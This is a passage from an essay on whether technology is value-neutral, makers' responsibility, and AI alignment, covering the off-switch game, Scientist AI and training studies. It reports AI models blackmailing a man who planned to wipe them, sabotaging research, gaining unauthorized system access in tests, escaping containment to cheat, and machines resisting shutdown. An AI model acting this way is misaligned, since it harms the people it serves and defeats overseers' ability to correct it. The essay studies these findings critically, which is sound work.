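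The agents they have in mind contain a model that scores actions morally, and the scores affect which action the agent takes. This excludes systems that just happen to behave well, such as a cash machine, which reports balances truthfully but contains no representation of honesty.

As evidence they cite a test that Pan and colleagues built in 2023 from 134 text adventure games, in which the player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. Pan and colleagues labeled scenes and actions for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing and betrayal. One type of agent learned by trial and error to collect as many of the game's achievements as possible. In some runs the researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model that gave each available action an immorality score. A high score lowered the action's estimated reward, so the agent chose it less often. A second type of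 agent was itself a language model, GPT-4, and in some runs it received written instructions to be kind and not to lie, steal or harm others.

The agents with a conscience behaved better in ten of the 13 categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The language model with ethical instructions did slightly worse in deception and better in every other category. So designers can make an agent's conduct more moral, though not perfectly so. This is good evidence that some AI systems meet Swoboda and Lauwaert's standard. Pitt could still object that the agent endorses nothing, and that the scores reflect the opinions of the people who labeled the training examples. This objection is less convincing here than it was for bridges, because the machine does choose.

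Swoboda and Lauwaert treat the agents without a conscience as the value-free version, but by their own standard these agents do not seem value-free. One game awards an achievement for eliminating the hero's enemy, so an agent trained only to collect achievements is rewarded for shooting that enemy. Anyone who understood the training could have predicted more killing and stealing, so a designer who leaves morality out of such a system has not made it neutral.

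The AI case also weakens Miller's point about endurance. The subway's stairs are hard to remove, but a deployer can delete a paragraph of ethical instructions in seconds, so values in software may last only as long as the people who control the software want them to.

In the fake-photograph case, these tests give different results for different products. The university team's method repaints any marked part of a picture. It needs that ability to mend a torn photograph, so it fails Miller's test and may well be neutral. On Heyndels's account, though, it could become less neutral if most people came to use it for fake nudes. The lab's model is harder to classify. It can draw naked bodies because its training pictures included nudes, but painters and medical illustrators might want that ability too.

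The firm's app, as described, has an ordinary repainting feature. If the firm added an "undress" button whose software did nothing else, that button would clearly pass Miller's test. In the looser sense that Gabriel and Ghazavi use, even the university's method is not neutral, because it makes convincing fakes much easier to produce.

### Makers have duties even if tools are neutral

If Pitt is right after all, it might seem that makers are not responsible for how their tools are used, and some have said so. Miller discusses Albert Speer, the architect who became Nazi Germany's armaments minister. At the Nuremberg trials, Speer denied responsibility for the extermination of the Jews and said he had dealt only with technical matters. In his memoirs, he wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", which he attributed to technology's apparent moral neutrality.

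Pitt worries, conversely, that people who believe machines carry values will blame the machines for their own actions. Both worries are reasonable. But Speer's excuse fails even if all the materials he ordered were neutral, because his guilt depends on what he did and knew.

A more admirable example is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. During the Second World War he wrote a paper for a government research committee. Afterwards, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

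Wiener acknowledged that scholars customarily share information with anyone who seriously asks. But he argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing information is "not a necessarily innocent act", because those who worked on the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He believed that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, without protecting anyone at home. To avoid taking part in bombing defenseless people, he believed he had to take responsibility for who received his ideas. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

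Wiener was no friend of secrecy. He thought that wartime restrictions on what scientists could tell each other would, if they continued in peacetime, make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that it might sound arbitrary to censor himself, but wrote that "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." (He also conceded that his refusal was only formal, since the company could get the paper elsewhere.)

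His reasons in the letter concerned who was asking, what they wanted to build and what governments had recently done with such things, so they did not depend on whether a mathematical paper can contain values. A person can sincerely accept responsibility and still misjudge the consequences, and some of his beliefs were too sweeping. For example, guided missiles can also protect civilians by shooting down bombers.

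Wiener's letter appeared in the same year as Bridgman's paper against a special duty for scientists. The two men disagreed less than people often suggest. Bridgman denied that society could demand such restraint but did not object to individuals choosing it. Wiener chose it and publicized his decision so that others could "make their own independent decisions", but he did not argue that every scientist had to do the same.

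### Douglas's argument that the duty is general

Douglas does argue that the duty applies to every scientist. She separates the general duties that everyone has, such as not being reckless or negligent, from the role duties that come with a position. Scientists have many role duties, most of which serve the search for knowledge, such as reporting data honestly, answering valid criticism, reviewing each other's papers and training students. She asks whether these role duties cancel any general duties.

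Usually, taking on a role only adds duties. A new parent owes something extra to her child and no less to everybody else. Douglas accepts some exceptions, such as a defense lawyer who learns of a client's past crimes and need not report them, although another person might have to. But this exception works only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. In science, nobody else has the job of worrying about the consequences of an experiment so that the experimenter doesn't have to.

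Douglas argues that the pursuit of knowledge is not valuable enough to excuse scientists, because knowledge is one good among several and they have to weigh it against the others. Controlled tests on humans would be the best way to learn what chemicals do to the body. If knowledge outranked everything else, people would gladly hand over their children for these experiments, but nobody is willing to do that.

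This step proves a little less than it seems to. In the experiment on children, the scientist herself does the harm, while in most disputes about technology somebody else does it later using her results. A person could absolutely forbid the first kind of harm and still be relaxed about the second. To cover later harm, Douglas has to rely on the general duty of care, which she illustrates with someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer without considering how the fire might spread. The misuse of a published result differs from the spread of a fire because it involves another person's choice.

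In a later essay in Upworthy Science, *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Douglas discusses virologists who make viruses more transmissible or deadly in order to study them. She writes that anyone who deliberately released such a virus would be the most to blame, but that the scientists might share the blame if the misuse was easy to foresee.

The last step in her 2003 argument concerns whether anyone else could worry about consequences in scientists' place. Scientists make many consequential choices deep inside research, when they adjust a method or decide how to interpret a measurement, and these choices may not appear in the published paper. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, scientists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found that such a reaction was impossible, and it is hard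 to think of an outsider who could have checked. In the 1970s, biologists worried about the risks of splicing DNA between organisms and paused to work out precautions, which led to an earlier conference at Asilomar.

To relieve scientists of general responsibilities completely, overseers would have to follow every project at every stage and have the authority to change decisions. Scientists would then have very little autonomy, so they must either carry these responsibilities themselves or give up much of the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect.

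This is a persuasive reply to anyone who wants complete freedom and no responsibility. But as Douglas recognizes, the choice is a matter of degree. Scientists, for example, gave up some freedom when they accepted ethics boards' review of research on human subjects. The threat to autonomy also matters little to an engineer whose manager already picks her projects and approves her code, because she wouldn't lose much if an overseer did it instead. She still has the ordinary duty not to be reckless, so the first part of the argument applies to her, but the last part hardly does.

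Douglas thinks that the vast majority of research should continue, and that only unusual circumstances could justify forbidding a line of inquiry. The duty will sometimes slow research down, much as driving carefully makes a trip longer.

### Forge's wider view

In his 2008 book *The Responsible Scientist*, the philosopher John Forge reaches a similar position by a different argument. He holds scientists responsible for outcomes they intend, foresee, or could have foreseen, whereas what he calls the standard view holds them responsible only for outcomes they intend.

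In the opening chapter, *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, Forge argues that scientists can't call their work harmless just because it is pure research. Pure and applied research, he says, differ in their aims and settings but not in their content. A clockmaker uses the same relation between a pendulum's length and its swing that Galileo studied. When Enrico Fermi produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, he confirmed important physics and also took the first step toward making plutonium.

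Forge also rejects the idea that discovering a truth is good in itself. In his view, "good" describes how things go for people and other creatures with interests, so a discovery is good only if somebody is better off for it. This is more contentious than he makes it sound, because many people think it was good to learn the age of the universe whether or not anyone benefited. But his argument requires only that a true result can lead to great harm, which few people would deny.

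What a scientist should have foreseen depends on what she could have known. In their review *The Responsible Scientist*, Michael Arribas-Ayllon and Kristrún Gunnarsdóttir explain that Forge expects every scientist to know at least that science affects people. Researchers who promise public benefits in their grant applications can hardly claim not to know this. Forge accepts that scientists can only sometimes foresee where their work will lead.

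Forge therefore requires scientists not to cause harm, but only encourages them to do good by preventing harm. This is less demanding than the first Asilomar principle, under which researchers should aim at benefit, and less demanding than Greene's duty to push technology in a good direction. A mathematician who spends her career on a harmless but useless problem does nothing wrong by Forge's standard.

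Forge's reviewers are uneasy about his whole approach, which explains responsibility through the intentions and choices of individuals. They think he can do this only by isolating scientists from the places where they work. Real researchers compete for money and take orders, and other people sometimes hide information from them. The reviewers want detailed studies of how laboratories operate before anyone prescribes duties.

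The objection is a fair warning about blaming individuals. A junior engineer may not know what the sales department has promised, and she may lose her job if she asks. Forge's view partly allows for this, because concealed information affects what she was in a position to know, and he accepts that a role in a corporation reduces blame to a degree. Such pressures also don't show that individuals have no duties. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that careful individuals will be enough to make an institution careful. According to a University of Pittsburgh news page about him, Forge realized in 2016 that questions about science and social responsibility might not all reduce to questions about moral responsibility.

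Douglas and Forge would both ask whether anyone on the university team in the photo-editing case had considered how people might misuse the method. If nobody had, the good purpose of restoring old photographs wouldn't excuse the team. The team might still reasonably have published after considering the possible misuse.

Suppose that a stranger emails the team, explains that he wants to alter photos of women he knows so that they appear naked, and asks for help with the settings. A team member who helps him does something plainly wrong, whether or not the method embodies any values, and she could learn this from Wiener without having read Pitt.

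### From "not neutral" to "blameworthy"

A tool can also be far from neutral without its maker being at fault. Miller describes early color film, whose pigments captured light skin well and dark skin badly. Photo laboratories calibrated their colors with a standard picture of a white woman. Whether a particular chemist deserves blame depends on whether he knew, or should have tested, how the film performed on dark skin, and on whether he had any say in the formula.

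To get from the tool to the maker's guilt, an argument needs something like these steps:

1. The design makes a certain harm more likely.
2. The maker knew this, or should have known it.
3. The maker could have changed or withheld the design, at a cost that the risk justified.
4. Therefore the maker is partly to blame if the harm occurs.

The debate about neutrality bears only on the first step. Floridi is rather quick to describe the neutrality thesis as a failed attempt to shift all responsibility from designers to users. The attempt may well fail, but that doesn't show how much any designer is to blame. Gabriel and Ghazavi are more careful. They say that designers have a degree of responsibility because some foresight is possible, and should use that foresight early, while they have the most choice.

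That advice is sound but hard to follow. The university team had the most control over its method when the team could only guess who would use it.

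## The view that AI should be defined by its benefit to people

A researcher who can't tell who will use her work can still decide what kind of machine to build. Stuart Russell, who compared AI developers with bridge engineers, is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's best-known textbook. He thinks AI researchers have decided badly by aiming at machines that achieve whatever objective people give them. He wants them to aim instead at machines that achieve people's own objectives while remaining uncertain what those are.

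The usual aim worries him because nobody can write down everything they care about. A hospital scheduling system whose only objective is shorter waiting times might send patients home too early. It would be working as designed while sacrificing something the objective left out, and a more capable system would find more such sacrifices. King Midas had the same problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

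Russell therefore wants benefit to be part of what AI researchers mean by success, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job. His view makes the first Asilomar principle more specific, since it implies that developers should direct a machine toward what people want and assume that their description of it is incomplete.

### A robot with an off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Such a machine could therefore resist the safeguard Alan Turing suggested in 1951, when he said that people might cut the power "at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, shows when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

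The off-switch game has two players, a human and a robot that is considering some action. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait, in which case the human either allows the action or presses the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Nature draws that value at random and only the human learns it.

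Suppose a household robot plans to delete a folder that looks like duplicates. With probability 0.6 the folder really is junk and deleting it is worth +50. With probability 0.4 it holds the only copies of the family's photographs, and deleting it is worth −60. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who always judges rightly: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30

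Waiting gains 24 over acting at once, which is exactly the expected loss that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always judges rightly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

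Real people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability *e*, she blocks a good deletion with that probability and allows a bad one with the same probability. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 50 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 60 × *e* = 30 − 54*e*

This is more than 6 as long as *e* is below about 0.44. Waiting for someone who decides by flipping a coin is worth only 3, so the robot would do better to ignore her.

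The robot's confidence matters just as much. With the same stakes, the figures change like this:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 30 | 44% of the time |
| 80% | 28 | 40 | 23% |
| 95% | 44.5 | 47.5 | 6% |
| 99% | 48.9 | 49.5 | 1.2% |

A robot that is certain it knows what people want has no reason to wait for a decision from anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. Sometimes people would want it to go ahead. In the paper's example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". But a robot that is certain and wrong would also go ahead, and the family would lose its photographs.

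Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat mistakes more realistically than a single error rate does, because they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, E[π′] is the average of π′, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has most reason to wait when it is very unsure and she responds well to what is at stake. If she presses the switch at random, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to wait.

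In the paper's calculations, a robot served its customers best when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

The theorem assumes that the robot already has the human's good as its goal, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a modern AI system. It also assumes that there is only one human, that her wishes are roughly consistent, and that she can judge the plan when she sees it. In the model, the robot loses nothing by waiting, and the game is played only once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot could learn about them in some other way, it might disable the switch,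 find out what it needed, and then decide whether to act.

Because of these assumptions, the theorem cannot serve as a blueprint. It is still useful because it explains how a machine could have its own reason to accept correction and shows that overconfidence would remove that reason.

### Machines that only answer, and machines that remain tools

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, would prefer to avoid machines that act on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argued that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, and developers could use it as a guardrail on other companies' agents.

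In the folder example, a guardrail would take the human's place. The household robot would submit its plan to Scientist AI, which would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the deletion if that chance was too high. This would help a great deal with agents that make thousands of decisions an hour, since no person could check them all. But *e* would then be the guardrail's error rate, and the system's safety would depend on it.

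In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build such a system with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case for it, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

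Somebody can connect a system that only answers questions, such as Scientist AI, to software that carries out the answers. The combination would be an agent, whatever the system's developers intended. Scientist AI could also give a poisoner a truthful answer unless something stopped it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to building one system that has autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks nobody could control such a system and it could replace people wholesale. He is content with machines such as chess programs, driverless cars and chatbots, which lack this combination. A chess program is brilliant at only one thing, a driverless car acts by itself but only drives, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but may need constant human supervision.

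He would have developers build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful as long as it avoids that combination and people can control it to a degree that matches its power. He thinks such tools could transform medicine, science and education, and that people could combine them into larger systems while keeping human oversight. (He wants governments to enforce the boundary, partly through caps on computing power.)

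Greene complained about people who say they "just make tools" to avoid responsibility, while Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool so that people stay responsible for what it does. But his proposal does little to address misuse. The photo app that made the fake nude of a classmate has little autonomy and does one kind of job, so it counts as a tool by Aguirre's standard. He accepts that AI tools would still be highly disruptive and argues only that people can govern the risks, as they do with other powerful technologies.

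It is also unclear whether companies would limit themselves to building tools. Aguirre himself noted in 2025 that they were putting vast resources into autonomy. An assistant that books a flight is more useful than one that only lists the options, and customers who want that help will pay for it.

### Whether training can hit the target

All these proposals depend on whether developers can make an AI system behave as they intend, which researchers call alignment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed evidence about this. Some of that evidence suggests that developers can do it, and some suggests that they can't.

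In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied misbehaviour by AI models that had embarrassed Anthropic. In one fictional test, a model whose goal is to serve American interests reads a company's email and learns that a man who plans to wipe the model is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In other tests, models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over the three kinds of test.

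Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, or 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new examples, using extra instructions to make the assistant's answers give more thought to ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with 85 million tokens.

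A very different set of examples achieved the same result with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model never has to act. This is the study's most impressive finding, because the training looked so little like the test. The model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial, and misbehavior rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act.

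In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after it was trained on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The best of the extra instructions resembles Russell's idea: the model should acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action, be open about its disagreements and let humans make the final decision. That is encouraging for Russell, but it doesn't test the theorem, because nobody knows whether the trained model weighs its uncertainty in anything like the way the robot does.

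Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also warned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss problems.

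The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas close to the test could improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere. They said their tests covered a limited set of situations and that they had no systematic evidence about larger models. They claim that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, which could be true even if most carry over badly.

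Incidents that companies and testers reported in the summer of 2026 support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In a fourth, a model that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so these cases don't represent ordinary use. But Anthropic attributed them partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. That willingness is very close to what Russell feared. Anthropic had been using Kutasov's methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5.

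Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio wrote that agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Less than a year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Events since then support his worry more than his favorable judgment of the models.

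In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems that researchers can measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

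Developers can therefore probably reduce a fault once somebody has described it and built a test for it. Benefit to people is much harder to test. For example, waiting times alone would be a poor measure of how much a hospital benefits its patients.

### Faithful service to a malicious user

Even if alignment worked perfectly, a system that serves its user faithfully would serve a malicious user just as faithfully. Suppose the app in the fake-photograph case satisfied every assumption of the off-switch game, with the boy as the human. The app might be unsure whether he wanted softer shadows, so it would show him a draft and wait for his approval. It would give no weight to his classmate's humiliation, because she isn't a player in the game.

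Russell can reply that he wants machines to serve people's objectives, and that the classmate is a person too. This reply works for the fake photograph, because almost any sensible way of counting her interests would forbid it. In harder cases, the reply depends on whose benefit counts and how to combine conflicting interests. The off-switch game leaves out these questions because it has only one human.

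Developers have a more practical reply: train their models to refuse. The advice conversations in Kutasov's study already went beyond serving the user. Some involved people who could get what they wanted by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the assistant answered according to the constitution.

But further training can remove a model's refusals. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt on a model whose trained parameters were public, so that anyone could alter it. With a few hundred dollars of further training, Esvelt made the model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. A developer can therefore release a model with excellent values and have no control over the values of the version somebody is using a month later.

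### Nielsen's objection that understanding is dual use

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, thinks the difficulty goes deeper than bad users or removable safeguards. His argument concerns superintelligence and runs roughly as follows:

1. People will want AI systems that understand the world as deeply as possible, because such understanding brings enormous benefits.
2. Deep understanding is inherently dual use, meaning that it gives people power to do harm as well as good.
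3. Safeguards on particular systems won't contain this power, because other people will build systems without them.
4. So even perfectly aligned systems would bring the world closer to technologies that it may be unable to survive.

His main example for the second step is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He doesn't think people could have had the benefits without the weapons. For the third step, he points out that armies and many open-source groups are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous truths. He also thinks that understanding reality is a simple goal with an objective standard, whereas people disagree about what an aligned system should refuse.

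Nielsen adds that alignment research can make matters worse by making AI easier to sell. Partly for safety reasons, researchers developed a technique for training models on human ratings of their answers. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. He believes many people who work on alignment at the leading companies have made a catastrophe more likely, although he hopes he is "an ignorant boor and totally wrong".

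Some readers took him to be against alignment. He replied with the example of a swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would probably help her, but if she trains only her arms, she will eventually swim worse. He thinks alignment is likewise one part of making superintelligence safe for humanity, and that people have mistaken it for the whole.

He seems right about this. Aguirre agrees that many of the dangers, including war between states and the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if developers solved alignment. If a beneficial machine is one that reliably does what its owner intends, it could still make the world worse.

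The second step is less secure. Quantum mechanics is among the most general knowledge we have, and much useful knowledge is narrower. A system that finds tumors on X-rays helps radiologists but is of very little use to a terrorist. Nielsen also describes scientists who did separate benefit from danger. Some had been working out of curiosity toward mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules. When they realized that immune systems might not recognize such organisms, they published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work, while other research in biology continued.

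Nielsen could answer that this took a small group of specialists, and that a superintelligent system would let many more people do the same work. This is plausible, but his objection then depends heavily on how widely such systems spread.

The claim that alignment speeds up the race is hard to check. ChatGPT might have succeeded a little later with some other method, and chatbots that nobody could control would also have caused harm. Since companies will build products anyway, a researcher could reasonably think that safer products are worth some extra speed. Nielsen's history gives her good reason to ask who profits from her work, but it doesn't show that she should stop.

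### Protective technology first

Nielsen would rather see people strengthen society's defenses and institutions outside the AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued for a related idea, differential technological development, in which people speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version called d/acc, which emphasizes defensive and decentralized technology.

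If companies that make DNA to order screened every request for dangerous sequences, a cultist with a recipe for a virus would find it harder to get the materials, whether the recipe came from a misaligned AI, an aligned one that somebody had altered, or a library. Alignment can't offer this protection because it works on one system at a time. Nielsen gives the real example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.

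Protection is easier to agree on as a purpose for AI research than benefit in general, because people who disagree about the good life mostly agree that they don't want to die in a pandemic. But Nielsen admits that protective work will often bring less money and prestige than work on AI models, and that some simple weapons are very difficult to defend against.

Protective research can also be dual use. If the university team in the fake-photograph case built a detector for pictures made with its method, schools could use it to show that a picture was fake. But a forger could run his own pictures through the detector and adjust them until one passed.

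## The objection that "undirected" and "beneficial" are ill-defined

Researchers who focus on protection have a fairly clear target. The Asilomar research goal is much vaguer, and some of its supporters said so when Conn interviewed them in 2017.

Susan Craw, an AI researcher at Robert Gordon University in Scotland, found the wording "a little strange" because of "undirected". She would have put the beneficial part first because she thought it was better defined. Patrick Lin thought "beneficial" was the unclear word. He said it means different things to different people, and hardly anything benefits everybody. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, loved the word for much the same reason. He said people tend to assume that intelligence is always good, and he thought "beneficial" would force them to say who benefits and what they are prioritizing.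 The word does raise those questions, but thousands of people signed the principles without having to answer them.

Marcin Garbowski, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Lublin, complained in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) that many of the principles' terms have no clear definition and that the principles don't indicate any particular system of values. He wanted people to settle basic questions first, such as what a human being is and whether human flourishing depends on the amount of intelligence.

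The charge is slightly too strong, because the principles do name some values. Principle 11 lists dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and Principle 14 calls for AI to benefit "as many people as possible". But these values don't form a system, because nothing in the list determines which should give way when they conflict. A superintelligent machine that made most people richer and a few people poorer might satisfy Principle 14 but would fail Principle 23, which requires a benefit to all of humanity.

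The lawyer Richard Stevens (2021) argued in *Asilomar AI Principles* that "undirected" and "beneficial" are not opposites, so contrasting them encourages readers to assume that any directed intelligence is beneficial. Stevens was writing for the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, and he also warned of rule by experts with little evidence. He is right about the contrast, though, because a voice-cloning system that a gang trains to defraud pensioners is directed but harmful.

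### Four readings of "undirected intelligence"

The phrase could mean at least four things:

- research with no intended use;
- a general-purpose system, which its makers did not build for any particular task;
- a system with no goals of its own;
- a system whose goals nobody chose for human good.

If the drafters meant "undirected" to describe research with no intended use, they condemned a good deal of ordinary science. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces. In the checklist's guidance, the conference says it expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications", and asks authors to point out any direct path to harmful uses. A supporter of the principle could say that a theorem about how neural networks learn will help people indirectly, but almost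 any project would pass if indirect benefit were enough.

If "undirected" means general-purpose, the principle counts against the language models that many signatories have spent years building. The contrast between "undirected" and "beneficial" also fails, because a system can be both general-purpose and beneficial, as a public library is.

Most people would call a system with no goals of its own a tool. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, distinguishes a tool, which reflects its programmer's values, from an autonomous agent with its own values and needs. If "undirected" meant goalless, researchers following the principle would have to avoid making calculators and make well-meaning agents instead. The principle would also count against Bengio's goalless Scientist AI, and he presumably didn't read the principles this way when he signed them.

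That leaves systems whose goals nobody chose for human good. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that infinitely many intelligent agents are possible and that only a very small share have goals that suit people. In his view, most of the others would be malevolent or indifferent, and an indifferent one could be just as dangerous. This reading makes the best sense of the sentence, and it gives developers something definite to avoid, which is building a capable machine first and thinking about its goals later.

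Bruiger would object even to this version. He argues that giving a machine human values is trivial if the machine is a tool, because it already has its programmer's values, and contradictory if it is truly autonomous, because it will have values of its own. At most, programmers could pass on their values in the limited way that adults do to children. This is a good warning, but limited influence can still matter. Parents make a great deal of difference to children they don't control, and the training experiments on Claude changed how models behaved without making them reliable.

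A more serious limitation is that this reading hardly applies to misuse, because the app that made the fake nude had no goals for anyone to choose badly.

### A measure of intelligence that ignores the goal

It is possible to say exactly what intelligence looks like when nobody has chosen its goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

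Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
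- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of program.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a clever player will notice and change her guess.

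The formula has no separate symbol for the goal. The environment supplies the reward, so the goal is part of μ, and the sum covers every goal that a program can express. For example, suppose the shortest programs for two simulated hospitals are both 20 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the numbers simple. The agent receives reward when patients recover in one hospital and when they die in the other. Each hospital has a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in both hospitals adds about 1.7 millionths to its score. An agent that heals just as well but refuses to kill receives nothing in the second hospital, so it adds only half as much.

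The formula therefore precisely defines intelligence whose goals nobody chose for human good. Someone who wanted only to raise Υ would have no reason to care which hospital the agent worked in. This reading also differs from mere generality, because a general-purpose assistant can be trained to refuse to help poisoners, which would lower its score under the formula.

Legg and Hutter's examples show how much the measure rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past scores higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

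Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even Legg, one of the measure's inventors, conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. So the formula describes an ideal that few researchers could be said to pursue directly.

Legg and Hutter considered their measure less biased than human intelligence tests, whose mix of puzzles depends on their writers' culture and theories. But they also had to choose how much each environment counts, and they gave simpler environments more weight. They justified this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision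 Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

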